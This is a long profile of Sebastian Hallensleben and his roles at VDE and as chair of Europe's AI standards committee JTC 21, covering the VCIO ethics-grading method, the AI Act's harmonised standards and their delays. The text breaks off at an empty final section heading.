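# Sebastian Hallensleben: professional biography of the chair of Europe's AI standards committee

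## From physics to AI standards: education, early career and the standards system he entered

Sebastian Hallensleben, a German physicist by training, chairs CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's technical standards on artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the European Union recognises, set it up in 2021. Its main task is to write the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Since 2025 Hallensleben has also been Chief Trust Officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Before that he led the work on digitalisation and AI at VDE, Germany's Association for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies.

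The post matters because the AI Act leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. The Act places its detailed technical requirements on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes some AI for hiring and law enforcement, but it words those requirements broadly. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. A company that follows the standards can gain a legal presumption that its product complies, so engineers at many companies will probably work from JTC 21's documents to meet the law. The EU has already postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

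| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Not public | IT development and solutions architecture in finance and telecoms |
| Not public | International infrastructure projects; dialogue facilitation between academia, industry and policymakers |
| By August 2021, until at least July 2024 | Head of Digitalisation and AI, VDE |
| By 2023, and still in September 2026 | Chair, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 |
| From 2025 | Chief Trust Officer, Resaro |

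Table.Media's *Sebastian Hallensleben* (2021), a press profile published on 31 August, gives his title as head of digitalisation and AI at VDE. The public record does not give the year he joined. WAICF's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, a speaker page for an AI festival in Cannes, still listed him at VDE in 2024, as did the hosts of a German standards webinar on 18 July of that year. The earliest dated listing of him as chair of Europe's AI standards committee is a 2023 conference page, OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*.

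Undated speaker biographies are a poor guide, because most of them repeat one text. Hallensleben offers it on his AI Commons profile page, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, as a "short bio for speaking announcements and the like". Event organisers copied it, and some never updated it. Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, the speaker page for a Brussels forum in September 2026, lists him at Resaro in the heading and at VDE in the paragraph below. The OECD's expert profile, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, combines the two employers, listing him as a Chief Trust Officer at VDE. The clearest version is ETSI's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, which puts VDE under "previously". Because the biographies share a source, their agreement about his early career shows only that several websites repeat his own account.

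### Education and first jobs

According to Table.Media, an interest in astronomy led Hallensleben to physics, and he turned to digital subjects after his doctorate. The public record does not include his university, the subject of his thesis, the year of his degree or any employer before VDE.

He began his career in IT development and solutions architecture for the financial and telecoms sectors, according to EUREL's *Dr. Sebastian Hallensleben*, a CV from his VDE years. A solutions architect works out how software, databases and networks should fit together to meet a client's need, and turns vague requests into a specification that developers can build from. He later developed international infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water, and facilitated dialogue between academia, industry and policymakers, though the CV doesn't show which of these came first. Some of that dialogue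 was for federal research foresight, the German government's effort to anticipate developments that its research policy should take into account. No public source gives the countries, the projects or the results, so it is impossible to judge how well he did any of this work.

Of these jobs, the facilitation work is the closest to what he did later. On his AI Commons page, Hallensleben describes standardisation in similar terms: "At its core, standardisation is consensus building". He adds that the consensus must be concrete enough to guide engineers in their day-to-day work. The available sources do not show how he came to VDE or why he took up standards, so it is unclear whether the facilitation work led him there. StandICT's *Sebastian Hallensbelen* (the site misspells his name), a short profile from that period, lists blockchain, open innovation, recruitment and talent management among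 his interests, alongside AI. At VDE he later led the project behind VCIO, a method for grading AI systems on ethical values.

### National, European and international bodies

Hallensleben's position at VDE put him close to the standards-setting process. VDE, which describes itself as one of Europe's largest technology organisations (VDE, 2026), runs DKE, the commission responsible for German electrotechnical standards. DIN, the country's general standards institute, covers most other fields.

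The European system is built on these national bodies. CEN's members are the national standardisation bodies (CEN, 2026), and CENELEC has the same structure for electrical engineering. DIN represents Germany in CEN, and DKE represents it in CENELEC. The third recognised organisation, ETSI, works on telecommunications and lets companies join directly. AI doesn't fit neatly into the field of either CEN or CENELEC, and in June 2021 the two set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21 (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

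A company or researcher who wants to influence a European standard therefore usually starts in their own country's mirror committee, which follows the work of a European or international committee and forms the national position on it. For example, DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists a German committee on "foundational standards and conformity" for one JTC 21 draft, alongside the European group that wrote it, JTC 21's Working Group 2 on operational aspects. Some interest groups also take part at European level. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to that same standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

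National bodies also take part in ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Countries can choose whether to adopt ISO and IEC standards, but every CEN and CENELEC member must adopt European standards as national standards and withdraw any of its own that conflict.

JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 standard or write its own, and in 2025 it was doing both. In a newsletter post, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith called the committee's quality management draft "home-grown" and noted that it had overtaken a draft with the ISO/IEC number 24970 on the way to a ballot. Adopting an international standard saves work and spares exporters a second set of rules, but an international committee has no duty to follow EU law. SC 42's standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023, a year before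 the AI Act, so it could hardly match the Act's final articles. JTC 21 wrote a separate quality management standard and linked the two. iTeh Standards' catalogue page for the draft, *prEN 18286*, lists one annex on how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 and another on ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

### From Article 17 to a cited standard

That home-grown draft became EN 18286, the first standard written for a requirement in the AI Act to be cited in the EU's Official Journal. The requirement, in Article 17, is that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system, meaning a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the law. It must cover design, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities, and the effort should be in proportion to the provider's size. The article does not specify what counts as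 an adequate procedure for any of these.

To fill such gaps, the EU borrowed a method from its product safety rules. Under this method, the legislator sets the goal and the standards organisations work out the technical means. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a journal article, contrasts this with the EU's earlier digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. The European Commission described the sequence in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised organisations, they develop the standards, and a review follows.

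The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act did not become final until more than a year after the request, so the standards writers began work on a law whose text could still change. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August. European Parliament Research notes that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

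Working Group 2 drafted the text. In October 2025 the draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. The cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), carries a reminder that members must follow the common rules for making the finished standard a national one. A formal vote on the final text closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. National bodies then adopted the standard under their own numbers. Estonia's EVS, for example, lists it as EVS-EN 18286.

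EN 18286 applies to any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, with a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The announcement also says "This standard changes everything", which is an exaggeration for a quality management standard. It calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, but in July the standard did not yet have the legal effect of one.

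A harmonised standard is one that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. The citation gives the standard legal weight. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that the presumption of conformity depends on this citation. Under that presumption, authorities assume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still challenge the product if they have evidence against it. A provider may prove compliance without using the standard, but then it has to make the whole case itself.

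The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, in Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. For the three months before that, companies could buy and follow the standard but could not rely on it for the presumption of conformity. The citation came almost three and a half years after the first request.

It is less clear than the announcements suggest that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Smith wrote that the standard was meant to provide this presumption for that article, and CEN-CENELEC promises companies a "clearer route" to showing that they meet it. But in the amended request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 17 instead places a duty on the company. The standard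 is still the most authoritative reading of what a quality management system under the Act should contain, but a provider would need to check the terms of the citation before relying on the standard for legal protection.

JTC 21's work for the Act is also limited to high-risk systems, the only ones for which the Commission has requested standards. By October 2026, the Commission had made no request for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and had pointed their developers to a code of practice. European Parliament Research notes that the code cannot give a presumption of conformity.

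The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development at that point. The amending law of 8 July 2026 gave the committee more time to finish them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Act's rules for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as employment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and its rules for high-risk AI in already regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

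## Work at VDE: making AI ethics measurable and shaping German standardisation

By October 2019, Hallensleben was VDE's manager for digital technologies, as he is described in *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), a press release from DIN, DKE and the German economics ministry (then BMWi). At VDE, he helped develop offerings for companies, including a method for grading AI systems, a label based on the grades and a testing company.

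He also advised public bodies. His 2022 slide deck *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice* lists advice to members of the German parliament's study commission on AI and to three departments of the European Commission. It also lists a framework on the quality of AI training data for the federal labour ministry, and presents all of this as VDE's work. The public record does not show what he recommended or what the recipients did with it.

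Much of the work started from a complaint that AI ethics guidelines were vague. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report that Hallensleben led, says that organisations had published well over a hundred sets of guidelines. Nearly all named the same values, such as privacy and transparency, but left unclear what a developer should do or how an outsider could check that it had been done. Hallensleben wanted to make ethics measurable without overloading companies with paperwork. In *How we shape the future together with AI* (2022), he asks how Europe can protect fundamental rights without "chasing the illusion of total risk avoidance".

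### The AI Ethics Impact Group and VCIO

The AI Ethics Impact Group came together in 2019 under VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Seventeen people from eight organisations signed its report, among them computer scientists, philosophers and specialists in technology assessment. In his slides, Hallensleben credits VDE with conceiving and leading the work, but the two main tools already existed. VCIO builds on a 2016 paper by the philosopher Christoph Hubig, one of the signatories. The report's risk matrix comes from a 2019 proposal by Tobias Krafft, another signatory, and Katharina Zweig, who ran his laboratory in Kaiserslautern. Hallensleben led the group that combined the two tools into one scheme.

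VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency, and its criteria define what it means to fulfil it. Assessors usually can't see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which in practice are questions. Each question has a ranked list of possible answers, called observables.

The report uses three criteria for transparency: disclosure of where the data came from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. These have 12 indicators in total, one of which is who has access to information about the data and the model. The best answer is everyone, followed by all the people directly affected, then intermediaries such as regulators and courts, and finally nobody.

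Nobody can work out the right questions from the value by logic alone. The report illustrates this with Hubig's example of a lake. People who drink the water want a low phosphate level, but a higher level is better for the fish. People can support "water quality" and still disagree about which phosphate level is good. Those setting up a rating therefore have to negotiate at every level, including over details that look purely technical.

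The group chose six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Bertelsmann Stiftung says the choice is based on an analysis of more than 100 guidelines, but the table in Hallensleben's slides covers only 21 documents. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them, and transparency in 15. Human oversight appears in 12, and the group didn't make it a separate value.

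### Combining grades and setting thresholds

Each value gets a letter grade on a scale of five to seven levels, where A is the best. The design was based on the energy efficiency label on household appliances. There is no overall grade, so a buyer who cares most about privacy can look at the privacy grade first.

The AI Ethics Impact Group considered two ways to turn many answers into one letter. The first was to average them, as schools do when a D and a B make a C. The second was to set minimum requirements for each letter, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the result whatever the salt level. The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary. Checking a system for bias, for example, has no effect if the developer ignores the findings. The group conceded that a company with a B would have little reason to improve a single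 indicator, and suggested rewarding such improvements with a plus sign.

The letter describes the system, whatever its use. Whether a B is good enough depends on the use, which the risk matrix classifies along two axes: how much harm the system could do to people or society, and how far people depend on its decision. They depend on it less if a human can step in, or if they can switch to another system or challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm scores low on both axes when it picks clothing adverts and high on both when it controls access to medicines.

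The matrix has five classes. Class 0 needs no rating, and the group expected most AI systems to fall into it. Class 4, which includes autonomous weapons, permits no AI. A class 2 system might, for example, need at least a B on every value, but the report leaves the actual thresholds to regulators. In *Operationalising Trust*, a later slide deck, Hallensleben (2023) calls the acceptable level "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

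The report also called for the European Commission to give the framework a legal status similar to that of the energy label. The AI Act has no graded ethics label.

### The AI Trust Label of 2022

The 2020 report described its tables as neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use. It didn't settle which answers would earn which letter, so it could not yet be used to assign real grades. VDE filled that gap in April 2022 with VDE SPEC 90012, which Hallensleben presented as the AI Trust Standard and Label. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the text, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, and Hallensleben led the project. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum started it. Nine of the 17 other experts came from BASF, Siemens and SAP, companies that might want good grades for their own products.

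Calling the result a standard overstates its status. The consortium that writes a VDE SPEC doesn't have to include everyone with an interest, and VDE published no draft of this one. That falls short of the consensus among all relevant stakeholders that Hallensleben calls for in his own slides. In the same slides, he links an external audit under the SPEC to conformity with the AI Act for many products, but the SPEC could not provide that conformity by itself because it is not a harmonised standard.

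The SPEC reduced the six values to five. Justice became fairness, and environmental sustainability became a criterion under it. Every answer now had a letter and a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The biggest change was that the SPEC averages the grades, a method the 2020 report had rejected. Assessors average the indicators to grade each criterion, then average the criteria to grade each value, rounding each time.

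The example below uses an invented hiring tool whose maker keeps excellent records but can't explain the results to applicants. The answers and scores come from the SPEC's transparency tables.

| Criterion | The tool's answers | Scores | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data sets | Complete, structured records of the data's origin and characteristics | 0, 0 | A |
| Documentation of operation | Model and application fully documented for the relevant stakeholders | 0, 0 | A |
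| Intelligibility | Clearest model not chosen, and only authorities can see the evaluation; experts must adapt the explanations; interface suits one user group; explanations not designed for applicants | 3, 4, 3, 6 | E |
| Accessibility | Only authorities can see the system, its data, the data records and the attributes it uses | 3, 3, 3, 3 | D |

The four criteria score 0, 0, 4 and 3. Their average is 1.75, which rounds to 2, so the tool gets a C for transparency. Under the strictest version of the 2020 rule, where the weakest answer determines the grade, it would get a G. Both grades fail the report's example threshold for class 2, but a C on a label would give applicants a much better impression than a G would of a tool that can't explain its decisions to them.

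The SPEC limits this effect with "anchor" indicators. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. None of the transparency indicators is marked as an anchor, though, so good paperwork can still offset a poor explanation. Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't explain the return to averaging, but it solves the incentive problem acknowledged in the 2020 report, since any improvement can now count towards the grade.

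### Objections to grading ethics

One objection is that someone has to choose the weights. The 2020 paper acknowledges this and says that every choice of indicator is a value judgement that the people affected should negotiate. Its label also has no total score, so it avoids weighing one value against another. Within a value, however, the SPEC weights the indicators in a way that looks accidental and is hard to justify on ethical grounds. Each of the four transparency criteria counts for a quarter of the transparency grade, but they contain different numbers of indicators, so a record of where the data came from counts for an eighth of the grade and an explanation designed for the affected people counts for a sixteenth.

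Companies might also give themselves better grades than they deserve. Under an initial proposal in a footnote to the 2020 report, grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while companies could declare E to G themselves. This is sensible, since companies have little reason to lie to get a low grade. Hallensleben's later slides include both self-declaration and external audit, but no rule reserving the better grades for audited products. The SPEC also lets a company that builds a product from bought-in parts rely on the supplier's proof for those parts without a further check.

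The 2020 report warns that rules about a company's processes can invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It therefore combines requirements for the process and the system. But many of the SPEC's questions are about documents and procedures, which large companies can produce more easily.

The letter grades also suggest more precision than the answers support. On one question about human oversight, a system gets an A if the intended user understands its actions with "no effort" and a B if it takes "little effort". Two careful assessors could easily disagree. Neither document reports a trial in which separate assessors graded the same system, which would show how often they disagree.

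Other grades are precise but give a buyer little information. The first of the three privacy criteria consists of one question, whether the organisation complies with the EU's data protection law, and the only possible grades are A and G. A company that obeys the law but gets a G on the other two criteria still gets an E for privacy. The 2020 paper describes its tables as a work in progress, which still fits the 2022 version.

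### Later use of the method

In October 2022 VDE and Confiance.ai, a French research consortium whose members included Airbus, Renault and Thales, announced that they would work together. VDE said the partners aimed to create a joint label by 2023. In July 2023 Hallensleben's slides still described the AI Trust Alliance, the body meant to run the label, as "under construction". No available source names a product that has carried the label.

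The method has had more success than the label. MISSION KI, a German project on trustworthy AI, used it for a voluntary quality standard for low-risk systems. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project's test criteria draw on SPEC 90012 and two other German catalogues, and its test procedure follows the VCIO steps. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced the standard in November 2025 and named PwC Germany and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS among the partners. Nora Dörr managed VDE's part. The announcement doesn't mention Hallensleben, who joined Resaro that year. VDE now sells evaluations under the standard, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and still offers SPEC 90012 for free.

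### The German standardisation roadmap

Hallensleben also worked on which AI standards Germany should push for. DIN and DKE started a roadmap for these standards with the economics ministry in October 2019, at a Berlin event with about 300 participants. The computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster chaired the steering group. Hallensleben was probably a member, since his slides list the group among VDE's activities. At the launch, he said that DIN and DKE were joining forces to bring together the important minds across industries and disciplines.

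The first edition, planned for autumn 2020, covered seven topics, from basic terms and ethics to medicine. DIN and DKE's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, a summary of that edition, gives five recommendations:

- data models that let AI systems from different companies work together
- a basic security standard for AI across all industries
- a quick first check of whether a system could endanger people's rights or democratic values
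- a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop reliable test procedures
- the use of practical cases to find out where standards are missing

The quick check resembles the first step in the AI Ethics Impact Group's scheme, which also exempts harmless uses from further work. The group had reported that some standards committees received parts of its approach favourably. Since 300 experts worked on the roadmap, the resemblance alone doesn't show that the idea came from Hallensleben. The summary names him at VDE and Filiz Elmas at DIN as contacts for anyone who wanted to take part in AI standardisation.

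DIN and DKE approved work on a second edition in November 2021, this time with three federal ministries. About 600 people attended the online launch, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*. DIN and DKE published the edition later in 2022 as *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*. The public record doesn't show what Hallensleben contributed to it.

The two organisations also have a joint committee on AI, NA 043-01-42, to coordinate the roadmap and start international projects from Germany. DKE's *That was electrotechnical standardization 2021* (2021) lists its creation under November 2021 but also says it had done this work since 2019. The committee has working groups that follow international ones. For example, DIN's *ISO/IEC 25059* (2023), a catalogue entry for a standard on AI quality, pairs the committee's trustworthiness group with the one in SC 42. Neither page names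 Hallensleben, and there is no public evidence that he led the committee.

DKE produced other AI documents through its own experts. In January 2021 it presented VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a guide to developing trustworthy AI systems, from a working group that DKE says included Henrik Putzer and Harald Rueß. A DKE paper on AI in the energy industry followed in July. VDE runs DKE, but that alone is no reason to credit Hallensleben with either document.

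### The AI Quality and Testing Hub

By 2022 Hallensleben described a shift "from AI Ethics to AI Quality" in his talks. VDE and the state of Hesse founded a company for this purpose, the AI Quality and Testing Hub (AIQ). In VDE dialog's *VDE and State of Hesse open AI Quality & Testing Hub*, he said the quality of AI was harder to prove than that of a car because the field had "no testing tools and no standards to certify against". He also argued that companies could compete on quality only if someone could measure it. VDE promoted the hub at a summit near Frankfurt Airport on 2 November 2022.

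*VDE info*, a project page of Stuttgart's high-performance computing centre (HLRS), lists founding the hub among the VDE team's work. No available source says that Hallensleben ran the company. Joachim Bürkle, previously at the German railways' IT subsidiary, took over as its head on 1 July 2026, according to VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026).

The hub tests AI systems and was a partner in MISSION KI. VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* advertises the hub's independent audits alongside VDE's consulting on complying with the AI Act. VDE therefore helps to write the criteria, advises companies on meeting legal requirements and co-founded a company that checks the results. Combining these roles makes it easier to turn a standard into a working test, but it also gives VDE a commercial interest in more testing.

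### Identity and trust online

Hallensleben also worked on how people can trust what they see online. He chaired a working group on Trusted Information at StandICT, whose profile of him says that automated fakes call for a "fundamental rethink" of how people build trust. Table.Media's August 2021 profile, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, quoted him in its headline: "We need an identity infrastructure".

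His team at VDE proposed "authentic pseudonyms" to support a principle it called "One Person, One Voice", according to HLRS. The HLRS page doesn't explain the design, but such a pseudonym generally lets someone write under an invented name while a website can still check that they are a real person and haven't opened many other accounts. The team also worked on "trust anchors", which are sources people can rely on when checking a claim, and on ways to verify products.

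This approach could make it much harder for one person to imitate a crowd with automated accounts. It would do less to reduce false information, because a verified person can still lie, post text written by AI or lend out an account. It would need an issuer that everyone accepts, and safeguards to stop that issuer from linking pseudonyms to names. The public record doesn't show how Hallensleben would handle these problems, or whether any website adopted the idea.

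## Chairing JTC 21: appointment, procedure, delays and criticism

CEN and CENELEC started work on AI in 2019 with a focus group, a temporary body whose October 2020 report contributed to a review of the standards Europe would need. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 two months later. The committee's official scope, according to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, is to serve European market and social needs and to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values".

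Hallensleben was chair by 2023. The public record doesn't show when he took the post, who nominated him, how long his term lasts or whether the committee has renewed it. It also doesn't show whether he belonged to the focus group. According to CEN's training slides, a technical committee appoints its own chair, so the choice lay with JTC 21. He kept the post when he changed employers. *Europäischer Ansatz für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hallensleben, 2024), a slide deck for a talk in Austria, lists it beside his job at VDE, and *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025) lists it beside his job at Resaro.

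### What the chair can decide

The chair of a technical committee seeks consensus, stays impartial between the national delegations and cannot dictate the text of a standard. Consensus means that no important group maintains a serious objection; it does not require unanimity. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for a long time, and the chair has few ways to respond except persuasion and the timetable.

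In his 2025 slides, Hallensleben said that the national standards bodies of about 25 countries held the decision-making power. He contrasted this with the code of practice for general-purpose models, on which the Commission's AI Office made the final decision. National bodies also provide administrative support. Danish Standards provides it for JTC 21, according to the cover of the draft quality management standard on the website of ELOT, the Greek standards body.

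In *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, slides for a talk in Nicosia on 27 January, Hallensleben (2026) counted about 200 experts working directly in JTC 21 and more than 1,000 at national level. He called this a record size and attributed it to the range of interests and applications and the high profile of AI. The experts work in five groups. The examples below come mostly from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

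| Group | Field | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| WG1 | Strategic advice | Overview of the standards for the AI Act; task group on inclusiveness |
| WG2 | Operational aspects | Risk management, quality management, conformity assessment |
| WG3 | Engineering aspects | Data sets, bias, computer vision, language processing |
| WG4 | Foundational and societal aspects | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy, environmental impact |
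| WG5 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specifications, with ETSI and the EU agency ENISA |

According to a diagram in Hallensleben's 2024 slides, new projects reach these groups in two ways. WG1 looks for legal requirements that existing work from ISO, IEC, ETSI and others doesn't cover, and experts and national committees can also propose topics. Either way, all the national bodies vote before a project starts.

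### The "two deliverables" argument

In Nicosia, Hallensleben argued that standardisation delivers both a visible set of consistent technical documents and an invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders", which he equated with legitimacy. He said this consensus has to bridge disagreements between, for example, safety and security experts, EU and non-EU companies, AI providers and the organisations that deploy their systems, large and small companies, and industry and civil society.

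The argument helps to explain why JTC 21 is slow. If documents were the only product, a few good engineers could write them in months. It also addresses the problem that nobody elects the people who write standards. The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the ones for the AI Act involve more than engineering. In a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how much safety and protection of fundamental rights is enough.

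Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Hallensleben's argument answers only the objection about legitimacy, and only if those with a stake in the result really take part. The membership of JTC 21 and any shortcuts in its procedure therefore matter more than they would for a committee on plugs and sockets.

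### How prEN 18286 became a cited standard

Working Group 2 wrote the draft quality management standard under a convenor from Small Business Standards (SBS), an association that represents smaller companies.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that would have been the easy option, and decided that it could not meet Article 17 of the AI Act. The two defined risk differently, and their management systems had different aims. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be the company's own, while the Act defines it as the chance and severity of harm.

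In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. They explain the law and warn the experts about text the Commission would reject, but they don't vote or draft.

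Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on its text on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC. The draft went to enquiry on 30 October, seven weeks after the due date in the iTeh Standards catalogue. National bodies could collect comments from anyone interested until the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. After an enquiry, the working group decides which comments to accept and changes the text, a stage called comment resolution. National bodies then hold a formal vote on the final version. CEN-CENELEC closed the vote on this standard on 11 June 2026 and published it in July, about six months ahead of the catalogue's original forecast.

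The Commission then had to decide whether to cite EN 18286. It often relies on outside consultants to assess standards, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff, with the consultants' checklist. Under the checklist, a standard should have clear wording and reproducible tests, and its requirements should apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last condition, because it is about how a company organises itself. The Commission still cited the standard on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's agreement, and announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

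### Missed deadlines

The committee missed both of the Commission's deadlines: April 2025 in the first request, M/593, and August 2025 in the amended one, M/613. Hallensleben's own forecasts slipped as well:

| Date of talk | Drafts and enquiry | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Drafts by the end of 2024 | Publication by the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| May 2025 | Enquiries mostly from the third quarter of 2025 | Comments resolved mostly in late 2025 and early 2026 |
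| January 2026 | Enquiries mostly from November 2025 to May 2026 | No date given |

In June 2024, Hallensleben expected companies to have about half a year to apply the published standards before the high-risk rules took effect. The first draft to reach enquiry, prEN 18286, did so ten months after he had expected all of them to get there. By January 2026, he had added a question mark to the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems. The European Commission had by then proposed amending the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

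Hallensleben had anticipated much of the trouble. In the Austrian talk, he named four risks: limited capacity in European standardisation, delays in international standards, the Act's high demands and room for interpretation, and diverging interests that made consensus hard. To address the limited capacity, he proposed building on international standards wherever possible, but the Commission ruled that out for quality management when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001.

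To address the diverging interests, he proposed regular analyses from the Commission's research centre, political support from the Commission, and a reminder of what would happen if the experts failed to agree. The Commission could then replace the standards with its own technical rules, called "common specifications", and he thought everyone would dislike the effects. Such a reminder is a sensible way to make people compromise, but it works only if they believe the Commission would write the specifications. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It also said it had no plans for common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

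The blame for the delay is hard to divide. The Commission requested standards for a law that was still changing, and less than three months before the first deadline it was still clarifying what it expected of the standards. But CEN and CENELEC had accepted that deadline, and Hallensleben repeated an optimistic timetable in public after the Act's text had settled.

### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, froze new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a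 standard to be published directly after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reported their concerns without giving details, but the new arrangement may explain them. The working groups receive the six drafts "for information and final comments", after a smaller group has settled most of the text. If a standard then skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next edition. A national body could find a serious flaw and be outvoted, and companies could then use the flawed edition to show that they comply with the law.

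CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that each draft would still go to its working group and to a public enquiry. It also said it had consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. These are fair points about access, but they don't address the loss of the last chance to correct a text before publication.

Hallensleben's part came after the decision. According to ETUC, he prepared a plan with the convenors and project leaders for carrying it out that took the experts' concerns into account. The plan isn't in the public record, so it is impossible to say how much it changed. There are signs of caution, however. His January 2026 timeline still included a stage between the enquiry and the final text for resolving comments and producing "mature content", and EN 18286 went through the usual formal vote.

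### Standards and deadlines in December 2026

By early December 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the Commission was known to have cited. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which the Act doesn't require. The standards on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts.

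The committee was still restructuring some drafts at a late stage. In November 2025 a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and by July the committee had split it into three. No available source shows that any of the remaining standards has been published since, so most of them seem unlikely to meet the boards' target of the end of 2026.

The amending law of July 2026 made this less urgent by moving the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for regulated products to August 2028. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that speed, a draft that entered enquiry in May 2026, the end of the period Hallensleben gave in January, would be cited in April 2027. Companies would then have about seven months to apply it before the first of these rules apply, roughly what he had promised them in 2024. A draft that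 entered enquiry after the end of 2026 would probably be cited too late for the December 2027 date.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for setting a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal includes clearer deadlines and clearer rules for common specifications. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation. The comparison is rough, because the average may count from a different starting point, but it suggests that the original two-year deadline was unrealistic from the start.

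### Industry weight

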